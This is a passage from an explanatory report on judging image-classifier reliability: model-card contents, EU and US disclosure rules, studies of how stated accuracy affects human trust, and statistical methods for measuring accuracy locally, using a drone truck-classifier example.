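Most cards contain less information than the fish detector's. Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that 32,111 (43%) had cards. Those models received about 90% of all downloads, so a typical user was likely to find a card, though not necessarily a useful one. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

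| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built the model, which is what another developer would want to know. An operator needs the evaluation section, and fewer than one card in six had one. When the researchers sorted the sentences in these sections by topic, they found performance figures in only 27% of the sections and descriptions of the test data in 38%. So roughly 4% of all cards had an evaluation section that reported results, although the sorting was automatic and may have missed some. The results also tended to be averages over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group.

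The limitations sections were not always specific either. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production. A disclaimer like this doesn't help an operator decide whether the probability that the classifier is right is 0.90 or 0.40.

These counts are four years old, and Hugging Face was growing quickly at the time, so they don't describe today's cards. The share of cards with a training section was rising then, but the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. A more recent review, published in 2024 and cited by Ventura and colleagues, looked at dermatology apps, which let the public use classifiers directly. It found limited validation and inconsistent openness about the evidence behind the apps.

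Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when a model gets a better card. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone.

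In the first of two batches, with 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison group. In the second, with 16 models, they rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but the evidence for an effect is mixed.

Downloads are a poor measure of whether a card helps people judge a model, because an accurate card for a weak model should discourage some users from downloading it. The experiment did not examine what users believed about the models or whether they used them well.

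### Legal duties to supply the information

Some operators have, or will soon have, a legal right to much of the information that belongs on a model card. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training and test data. Article 15 requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Neither article specifically requires a reliability diagram or the base rate in the test data, so a provider might comply without giving the operator enough information to calculate a predictive value.

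These duties were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not help the drone operator even then.

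In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision aids from regulation as medical devices if health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a skin-lesion classifier for doctors would normally need review by the device regulator.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers certified health-record software. Since January 2025 it has required the makers to give users certain facts about the predictive tools they supply, including intended use, training data and measured validity. This is close to a compulsory model card. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals would be wise to require the same disclosures in their contracts.

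### What stated competence does to people

Each of the four experiments below varied a sentence, a figure or a few examples of the kind a model card might contain. Most measured reliance on the model, and none tested how a full card affects the errors in operators' stated probabilities.

The most encouraging result comes from a military simulation in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) summarises their findings in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If there is no answer, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder.

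The researchers measured people's reliance on the aid by how ready they were to shoot. They could calculate the optimal readiness from the aid's reliability, how common enemies were and how serious each kind of mistake was. Someone who departed from this optimum was relying on the aid too much or too little.

Participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. How the figure is displayed may also matter. In a later experiment from the same project, people relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was part of the identification display than when it appeared separately. A figure on a model card may therefore help less, since the operator might have read it weeks before seeing the classifier's output.

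The participants in this simulation received a figure that was correct for their task, so unlike most readers of model cards, they didn't have to adjust it for a different base rate or different conditions. The experiment therefore supports giving operators a correct local figure more than it supports giving them one from the developer's test.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy...*, report less success with stated accuracy. In the first study, 281 people predicted the outcome of loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some saw the system's accuracy, and some also saw an analogy that compared that accuracy with something familiar. The analogies did not help people to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A second study, in which 248 people saw analogies from several domains,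 had the same result.

The researchers suspected that participants relied too little on the system because they overestimated their own ability to judge loans. This might explain the difference from the military simulation, where participants probably felt less sure of themselves. A person can therefore understand a system's accuracy and still not act on it. The drone operator, who can't make out the vehicle at all, has less reason to ignore the accuracy figure than someone who feels able to judge a loan application.

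#### Claims of testing without a figure

Many descriptions of AI systems mention testing without giving any results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how people respond to such claims. In 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

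Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the image obscured. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions and others as "still undergoing testing", but gave no accuracy figure for any of them.

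Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two, with rates of 11.7% and 11.4%. (A summary table in the same paper has higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the pattern is more dependable than the exact levels.)

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested adviser to an untested one is reasonable, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets responded to a description, and there was no accuracy figure to show whether they had responded by the right amount. An operator who reads "extensively tested" on a model card is in the same position and should ask for the results.

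The cadets were also less likely to accept wrong advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the image, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only trials with wrong advice were analysed, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. West Point's training might explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had also been more accurate in practice (77% against 52%), and they took part three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

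Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the paper describes as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each judged five easier aircraft and received AI advice on 44% of them, which gives about 519 trials, close to the paper's count of 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

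#### Telling people about a model's limitations

Ventura and colleagues came closest to testing the contents of a model card. The 418 participants in their skin-lesion experiment each saw 15 cases. Each case included the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The reliability score measured how closely the case resembled the training images. Participants rated trust, trustworthiness and accuracy for each case. Only the accuracy ratings could earn a bonus, which went to the 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best.

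All participants learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. The rest of the introduction came in five versions. The table gives each group's average ratings, with trust and trustworthiness combined, before adjustment for differences between participants.

| Version of the introduction | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67% | 69% |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 70% | 70% |
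| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71% | 73% |
| One example of each | 71% | 72% |
| One example of each, plus a warning about limitations | 73% | 75% |

The warning was that rotating or blurring an image, or changing its brightness, could greatly alter the prediction for the same lesion. Still, the group that received the warning gave the highest ratings, about 6 percentage points above the group that saw no examples. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. A similar gap on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared after the same adjustment.

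The study doesn't show why the ratings rose. Openness about weaknesses may have made the developers seem more trustworthy, or the longer introduction may have made people feel they understood the system better. Whatever the reason, a limitations section doesn't necessarily make readers more cautious.

Whether a higher rating was more accurate depended on how good the predictions were. Ventura's team compared the ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases that each participant saw. The difference between the warning and no examples was statistically significant on three of the six measures for trust ratings and on four for accuracy estimates. The examples on their own made no consistent difference, whether they showed the classifier at its most confident or its least confident.

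The cases that people saw seemed to matter much more. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The choice of set explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in ratings, but 31% to 33% of the variation in calibration, defined as the distance between a rating and the measure of performance. The researchers concluded that participants were detecting differences in the quality of the predictions.

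Part of this effect may come from the way they measured calibration. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70%. If the classifier is right on 70% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, people who saw the first set have a calibration error of zero, and those who saw the second have an error of 20 points. The case set then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody adjusted their ratings to the cases. The smaller effect on the ratings is better evidence that people responded to the cases.

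Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because the researchers never showed them the true diagnoses. They could react to a low reliability score or an odd-looking map, but they couldn't find out that a confident prediction had been wrong, so it is not surprising that the researchers found no improvement in calibration over the 15 cases. The sets were also unusual, since each contained at least one confident mistake and several cases where the scores and the map conflicted.

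The study collected almost everything needed to measure operator calibration. Participants estimated the accuracy of each prediction on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers knew which predictions were right. They compared average ratings with the performance figures but did not calculate Brier scores. They have published their data, so someone else could check whether the warning about limitations reduced the errors in people's estimates for individual predictions or only raised their average rating.

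## Measuring performance where the model is used

Even an accurate and complete model card describes how the classifier performed on the developer's images. To find out how often it is right on this road, someone has to check a sample of its labels there.

### How far performance can fall

The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of health-record software, supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which here means the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.50. Epic had reported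 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so the predictive value of an alert was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, about two thirds of the total. Only 7% of patients developed sepsis, and a low base rate lowers the predictive value of any model, so the 12% alone doesn't prove that the model did worse in Michigan than in Epic's tests. The fall in the area under the curve is better evidence, because that measure doesn't depend on the base rate. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't describe the current version.

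Other falls in accuracy are smaller. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that identify land use in satellite images. They made nearly 29,000 comparisons between a labelled test set and a separate batch of images, often from a different distribution. In about 8,400 of them (29%), accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the batch than on the test set. The comparisons reuse the same images many times, so the 29% doesn't predict how often a new user would see such a fall. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, by contrast, average accuracy fell to 0.15 under the heaviest simulated cloud. An operator can't tell from the model card how large a fall to expect.

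### Taking a local sample

A unit that wants its own figure can get one in five steps:

1. Define the environment. Write down the area, altitude, season, time of day, camera, model version and threshold, because the result will apply only to that combination.
2. Save every output and draw the sample from the saved outputs at random. Sample vehicles rather than video frames, since 30 frames of the same truck amount to one check.
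3. Establish the truth without the model's help. A patrol can look at the vehicle, or an analyst can examine a sharper image without seeing the label.
4. Count the correct labels separately for each score band and each condition that might matter.
5. Repeat the check at regular intervals, and whenever something on the list from step 1 changes.

Suppose the unit does this and checks 40 "military truck" labels with scores between 0.85 and 0.95. Only 14 are right, or 35%. Another 40 labels from the same road might have given 12 or 17, so the unit also needs a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

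$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of checked labels that were correct, n is the number checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the unit repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

| Labels checked, scores 0.85 to 0.95 | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
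|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22% to 50% |
| Open road only | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44% to 84% |
| Village only | 2 of 22 | 9% | 3% to 28% |
| All, with a sample ten times as large | 140 of 400 | 35% | 30% to 40% |

Forty checks are too few to distinguish an accuracy of 30% from one of 45%, but more than enough to rule out the 90% shown on the screen. The patrol's earlier result of 40 right out of 100 is well within the interval. Accuracy also clearly differs between the two conditions, even though each estimate is rough. A simpler textbook formula, which omits the z² terms and uses only p̂ plus or minus a margin, would put the lower limit for the village at −3%.

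The unit needs about four times as many checks to halve the width of the interval. At an accuracy of 35%, a margin of 10 points either side takes about 90 checks, and a margin of 5 points takes about 350. Splitting the sample by condition leaves fewer checks for each estimate, so it makes sense to choose in advance two or three conditions that are likely to matter.

### What spoils the sample

Checking only the labels that somebody acted on can give a misleading accuracy figure. It is the most tempting shortcut, because acting on a label already reveals whether it was right. Suppose 35 of 100 labels are right, and the commander sends patrols to the 30 that look most convincing. The patrols find 21 trucks, so the unit records an accuracy of 70%. Of the 70 labels that nobody followed up, only 14 were right, or 20%. The recorded figure is accurate for labels that convince the commander, but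 far too high for the rest.

To find the trucks that the classifier missed, the unit also has to check some of the vehicles that received labels other than "military truck".

The operator may also learn the correct label late or never. Pouget and colleagues give the examples of reoffending, which courts learn about only much later, and of medical treatments, where nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without them. Suppose the unit draws 50 labels, but 10 of the vehicles have driven away before the patrol gets there. If 14 of the 40 labels it can check are right, the share correct among those is 35%. Across all 50, the share would be 28% if all the missing labels were wrong and 48% if all of them were right. The unit should report this range along with the 35%. Dropping the missing labels assumes that they are right as often as the others, and parked vehicles may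 be easier or harder to classify than moving ones.

Reference labels are also of little use if the model influenced them. An analyst who sees "military truck, 0.90" next to a blurred image is likely to label it a truck. In a hospital, an alert may prompt extra tests, which find cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded and so make the model look better. The remedy is to hide the model's output from whoever labels the vehicle. If the images are ambiguous even to people, having a second person label them independently will at least show how often the two disagree.

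Random checks can also miss errors on rare classes. On the road in the first section, 69 of every 1,000 vehicles were military trucks, and the classifier missed 7 of them. It gave some other label to 845 vehicles, so a random check of 100 of those would find fewer than one missed truck on average. The unit could easily find none and conclude that the classifier never misses a truck, when it misses one in ten. It would be better to check a larger share of the vehicles that nearly received the truck label, and to weight the results. If the unit checks half the labels in one group and a tenth of those in another, each check in the second group has to count five times as much in the overall figure.

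After an update to the model, the unit should start a new count, because the old record applies only to the previous version. If the unit kept the images and the patrol's findings, it can run the new version on them the same day. This will show whether the new version corrects the old one's mistakes, but not whether it makes new mistakes on vehicles that the old version labelled correctly and nobody checked.

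#### Noticing a change

Repeated samples will differ by chance, so the unit needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from manufacturing, the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart pioneered at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The chart plots the share of faulty items in successive samples, and a sample more than three standard deviations from the usual share triggers an alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens in roughly 3 samples out of 1,000.

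For a classifier, a faulty item is a wrong label. If the usual accuracy is 35% and each sample has 40 labels, the chart's limits are about 12% and 58%, so a fall in accuracy to 20% would usually go unnoticed. With 400 labels per sample, the limits are about 28% and 42%, and the same fall would almost certainly produce a result outside them. The method assumes that the checks are independent and that the inspectors work the same way each time. If a patrol becomes stricter about what counts as a military truck, that can set off an alarm even when the classifier has not changed.

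### Estimating accuracy without the truth

When nobody can check the labels in time, some methods can estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest is average confidence, the mean of the model's confidence scores. If the mean is 0.90, the estimated accuracy is 90%. Researchers have mostly used this method as a baseline for more complex ones, but Kivimäki and colleagues proved that, if the scores are calibrated for the data at hand, the estimate is right on average and gets closer to the true accuracy as the number of labels grows. They also worked out how far the estimate could be off by chance.

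The truck example shows how far off the prediction can be when that condition fails. The 40 labels that the unit checked had an average score of about 0.90, so the method would predict 36 correct labels, with a 95% range of 32 to 39. The patrol found 14 correct labels, well outside that range, because the range accounts for chance but assumes the scores are accurate for this road.

Other methods try to do without calibrated scores, and each relies on a different assumption.

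| Method | How it estimates accuracy | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Takes the mean score | The scores are calibrated for local images |
| Average thresholded confidence | Finds the cut-off below which the share of scores equals the error rate on labelled images, then counts the share of local scores above it | The same cut-off separates the right number of errors locally |
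| Difference of confidences | Learns from artificially degraded images how accuracy falls as the average score changes | Local changes resemble the artificial ones |
| Disagreement between models | Trains several models and measures how often they disagree | The models don't all make the same mistakes |

For example, suppose the classifier was wrong on 10% of the test images, and 10% of its test scores were below 0.62. If 25% of its scores on a new road are below 0.62, average thresholded confidence estimates its accuracy there at 75%.

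In simulations with two-class models, Kivimäki and colleagues found that average confidence often beat more complex methods, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. In many cases, the estimate's error rose with the model's calibration error. The earlier studies they review had conflicting results on whether temperature scaling makes average confidence better or worse. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software, but their proof doesn't depend on that. They also point out that researchers had tested most of these methods on thousands of images at a time, while a user usually wants an answer from a few hundred.

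#### The suitability filter

The filter that Pouget's team proposed in 2025 tests whether accuracy on the user's images is no more than a chosen margin below accuracy on the developer's test set. This is easier than estimating the accuracy itself.

The developer needs some labelled images that played no part in training or testing. For each one, the filter calculates 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest score and the gap between the top two logits. It fits a formula that converts these signals into a probability that the label is right, applies the formula to the test images and to the user's unlabelled images, and averages the probabilities in each set. Finally, a statistical test compares the two averages. The test assumes that the classifier is too inaccurate on the user's images, and the filter returns "suitable" only if the evidence against this is strong. Otherwise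 it returns "inconclusive", which can mean that the model is poor or that the user supplied too few images.

The results on satellite images were good. With the margin set at zero, the filter never returned "suitable" in the 8,400 or so comparisons where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the user's images than on the test set. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's images, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. For smaller differences, it made mistakes in both directions.

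The filter still needs its own probabilities to be calibrated. Suppose it estimates an accuracy of 85% on the test images and 72% on the user's, and the user will accept a drop of up to 15 points (the margin). The estimated drop is 13 points, so with enough images the filter returns "suitable". But if the true accuracies are 80% and 60%, the real drop is 20 points. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee calibration on the user's data without assumptions about how those data differ. They recommend occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from the user to correct the margin. In this example, the filter overestimates accuracy by 5 points on the test images and by 12 on the user's, so the margin should shrink by 7 points, from 15 to 8. The estimated drop of 13 points then exceeds the margin.

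#### Changes that the scores don't reveal

Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but a given image is as likely to show a military truck as before. More flights in haze would be an example. They state that the filter doesn't address label shift, a change in how common each class is. The drone operator faces label shift, because military trucks look the same on this road as they did in the test but are rarer. A third kind, concept shift, would occur if the enemy began to carry troops in ordinary civilian lorries. The images and scores could stay the same while the right answers changed.

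Label-free estimates are therefore more useful as a warning than as the probability that the classifier is right. If the scores on the road suddenly differ from last month's, the unit has good reason to send the patrol out again, but accuracy may have changed even if the scores look the same.

### What operators learn from experience

Whether an operator who has watched the classifier for a month can do without these measurements depends on what the operator saw. Psychologists distinguish between learning how reliable a system is by reading about it, which they call description, and learning by using it, which they call experience. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) note that people make systematically different decisions in the two situations, and that the reliability they perceive in an automated system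 usually differs from its actual reliability. They designed a direct comparison of the two using a system that warns people about phishing, the theft of passwords and other data through fake messages and websites. A related study, *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, defines experience as receiving feedback on one's choices.

This definition is stricter than the everyday one. An operator who sees 500 labels but never learns what the vehicles were has used the classifier without getting feedback. Participants in the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues also got no feedback, and their calibration did not improve over 15 cases.

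#### Feedback on each case

People can learn how accurate a system is from feedback under good conditions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) summarises experiments by Yu and colleagues in which a system picked out faulty products in a simulated factory and users received feedback after each interaction. Users perceived the system's accuracy correctly, and their trust settled at a level that matched it. But failures affected trust more than successes did, so an operator's impression may depend heavily on how recent or embarrassing the last mistake was. Nizri and colleagues cite a later study by Yu's group in which trust rose over time if the system was at least 70% accurate and fell otherwise.

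Their own experiments were less encouraging. After each of 20 forecasts, participants saw whether it had rained and then had to recall both the forecast and the outcome, so they could hardly have overlooked the feedback. As noted earlier, reported trust did not differ between the five versions, even though one paired the forecasts with random outcomes. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, but random outcomes should have been easy to notice.

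*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) also detected no effect on trust in an image-detection system from whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant. Participants who corrected the system's mistakes trusted it less than those who did not interact with it. Those who made corrections did notice improvement, though, since the ones who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was updating correctly than the ones who saw it stay constant. Correcting mistakes may lower trust simply by drawing people's attention to them. If so, the soldiers who check the classifier's labels could end up with a worse opinion of it than their own figures justify.

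Only one of these studies tested drone crews, and it was small. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 22 US Army drone operators fly a one-hour mission in a simulator. An aid alerted them to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each alert. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the others. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but on single items the operators with the more accurate aid rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain.

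The pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 operators they had planned for, and most of those who took part had already worked more than 12 hours that day. The researchers also didn't ask the operators how accurate they thought the aid was. But judging its accuracy would have been hard even for an alert operator with a perfect memory. In a mission with 20 alerts, an aid that is 90% accurate will typically get 18 right, and one that is 70% accurate will get 14. The 95% intervals for those results, 70% to 97% and 48% to 85%, overlap considerably, so an hour is too short to tell the two aids apart reliably.

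An operator is unlikely to remember how many of last month's labels were right, let alone how many of those were in the village. A written record keeps the count together with the conditions and the model version. An entry such as "Open road, version 2.1, scores 0.85 to 0.95: 12 of 18 correct" is short enough to display next to the label.

#### A reported tally compared with a stated accuracy

Two large experiments come close to testing such a record. In both, people predicted whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. At the start, most of them read how accurate the model had been on a large dataset. After 20 cases they saw how many the model had got right, and then they judged 20 more. They never learned the outcome of any single case, so what the papers call "observed accuracy" was a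 tally that the researchers reported to them.

Yin and colleagues told each of 1,994 people that a model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. At first, people given a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others, and the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in switching rates. After people saw a tally showing that the model had been right 80% of the time, the stated figure explained only about 1%.

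In a second experiment with 757 people, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and one of 90% still affected people after a tally of 100%, but had no significant effect after a tally of 55%. In a third experiment with 1,042 people, a higher tally made people follow the model more, whatever the model's stated accuracy. Stated accuracy could still matter after a tally of 55% when the gap was wider, at 50% against 90%.

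The researchers also looked for the rule people were using. The data best fitted a rule in which people compare the model's tally with their own and trust the model more if it did better, unless it fell well short of its stated accuracy. This is a sensible way to decide whose answer to use, but it doesn't produce a probability, and it doesn't help a drone operator who has no answer of their own.

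These experiments measured reliance and trust. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also asked 1,224 people for the probability, from 0 to 1, that each of the model's predictions was correct. They varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the tally (11 or 19 out of 20) and the model's scores (between 0.5 and 0.8, or above 0.8).

Among people who would later see the lower tally, those told the accuracy was 90% gave probabilities only 2.7 points higher in the first 20 cases than those told it was 60%. Both groups saw the same predictions and scores, so the 30-point difference in stated accuracy had almost no effect on what they believed about individual predictions. Higher scores raised their probabilities by 7.2 points. The researchers suspect that people started from the score because it was on the same scale as their answer.

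After the tally, the pattern differed by measure. The table gives the effect of each kind of information in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the group averages differed by half the typical spread between people.

| Higher value of | Stated probability | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
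| Tally over 20 cases | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The tally had by far the largest effect on what people did, but the score had the largest effect on the probability they gave. If people's answers varied about as much as in the first half, the 40-point difference between the two tallies moved their probabilities by only 4 or 5 points. So an operator could respond strongly to a local record when deciding whether to accept a label, yet still give the commander a probability close to the score on the screen.

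Rechkemmer and Yin consider it potentially irrational to rely so heavily on 20 cases, which seems too harsh. If a model is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen cases right is below 1 in 10,000, so people who saw that tally had good reason to doubt the stated accuracy. But the researchers had picked the cases to produce particular tallies. In the next 20 cases the model was right 80% of the time for everyone, so a tally of 55% was 25 points too low as a forecast and a tally of 95% was 15 points too high. The participants had no way to know that their tallies were misleading, and neither would an operator whose unit compiled its record from convenient cases.

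An accuracy figure can also influence people regardless of its size. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that in a task about spotting deception, people trusted a machine's predictions more when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one of 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect. This is a reason to write the local record as "14 of 40 correct" instead of "35% accurate". The count also shows how small the sample was.

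## Using information about the training data

The unit has counts for the open road and the village, but nobody has checked any labels for the snow-covered quarry the drone is filming this week. The operator can still find out which images the classifier learned from and consider how similar they are to the quarry.

### Training data, test data and the current image

When a contractor says that a classifier has good data, the operator should ask which data. The model learned from the training data, the developers measured its performance on the test data, and it now has to label the image on the screen. The training and test images may all be sharp and correctly labelled even if ice on the drone's lens has blurred the current image.

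Training data affect the chance that a classifier's label is right only by shaping the model, and a test measures the model directly. Suppose a classifier learned from badly labelled images but still gets 90% of a clean, independent test set right. For vehicles like those in the test, the operator should start from 90%. Lowering that figure because the training labels were poor would count the same fault twice, since any harm they did is already reflected in the 90%. Half a million excellent training images would be no reason to raise it either. Information about the training data is useful for cases the test doesn't cover, such as the quarry, or when the test itself is flawed.

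### What "data quality" covers

Some datasets come with a datasheet, the equivalent of a model card for a dataset. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) describes the format, which Gebru and colleagues proposed. It covers why and how the creators made the dataset, what it contains, its intended uses, and how they distribute and maintain it. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) mentions a related format, CrowdWorkSheets, for recording how people labelled the data. Gebru's team wrote mainly for developers choosing a dataset, so an operator has to pick out the relevant parts. The entries below are invented.

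| Property | Entry for the truck classifier | Effect on the operator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No snow in the training or test images | Test results may not carry over to the quarry |
| Label correctness | An audit found 10% of the test labels wrong | The test accuracy itself is wrong |
| Class balance | Half the vehicles are military trucks | The estimate changes wherever trucks are rarer or more common |
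| Amount | 40,000 training images of 300 vehicles | Little, if there is a good test |
| Age | Images from 2019 to 2021 | Test results may not carry over to newer vehicles |
| Provenance | Training and test images come from the same flights | The test accuracy is probably too high |

Coverage matters because a network learns whatever patterns separated the classes in its training images. Snow hides roofs and changes shadows, so those patterns may no longer work. IQT's *Detecting shifts in your data* gives the example of a model that learned to recognise cars from city images and then has to classify dune buggies in a desert. When there is a gap in coverage, the test accuracy may not apply and is more likely to be too high than too low, but the operator can't calculate a new figure from the gap alone. If the developers had tested the classifier on 200 snowy images, the operator could use that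 result even though the training set contained no snow.

The balance of classes in the training data affects the estimate because a classifier also learns how common each class is. A classifier trained on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles will overestimate the probability that a vehicle is a military truck on a road where military trucks are rare. The next section explains how to correct for this.

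People can easily overrate the amount of training data. One of Anik and Bunt's participants said that nothing else really mattered without a good amount of data. More images usually make a better model, but the test shows how much better. A large dataset can also lack variety. For example, 40,000 video frames of 300 vehicles show only 300 vehicles. The amount is more useful when the datasheet breaks it down by condition, because it then shows how well the data covers each one.

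A test result applies less well as it ages, but only if something has changed since. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that data are representative of a particular time and place. Images from 2019 are still useful if the enemy drives the same trucks in the same colours, but much less useful if it has repainted them. The operator should therefore compare the dates on the datasheet with what the unit knows about the enemy's vehicles.

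Provenance means where the images came from and who labelled them. If the developers cut each flight's video into frames and divided the frames at random between training and testing, nearly every test vehicle also appeared in the training images. The test accuracy is then higher than the accuracy on new vehicles, and only a test on separate flights will show by how much. An operator can also use provenance to identify who could have tampered with the images.

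### Wrong labels in the test set

A test marks the model right when its answer matches the recorded label, so wrong labels distort the result. In a two-class test, let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong, and assume that the annotators' mistakes are random and unrelated to the model's. The model gets a mark when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes two wrong answers agree:

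$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With a true accuracy of 0.90 and 10% bad labels, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With 5% bad labels the same model would score 0.86, and with 20% it would score 0.74. Anyone who knows e can solve the equation for the true accuracy, where m is the measured accuracy:

$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90. It cannot be used when half the labels are wrong, because every model then scores 0.50.

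Annotators' mistakes often aren't random, though. Suppose they labelled canvas-covered farm lorries as military trucks in both the training and the test images, and the model learned to do the same. If 100 of the 1,000 test vehicles are these lorries, and the model gets all of them and 50 other vehicles wrong, its true accuracy is 85%. But its measured accuracy is 95%, because its answers for the 100 lorries match the wrong labels.

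A more general formula covers both cases. Let c be the share of test images on which the model and the label are both wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a - e + 2c$$

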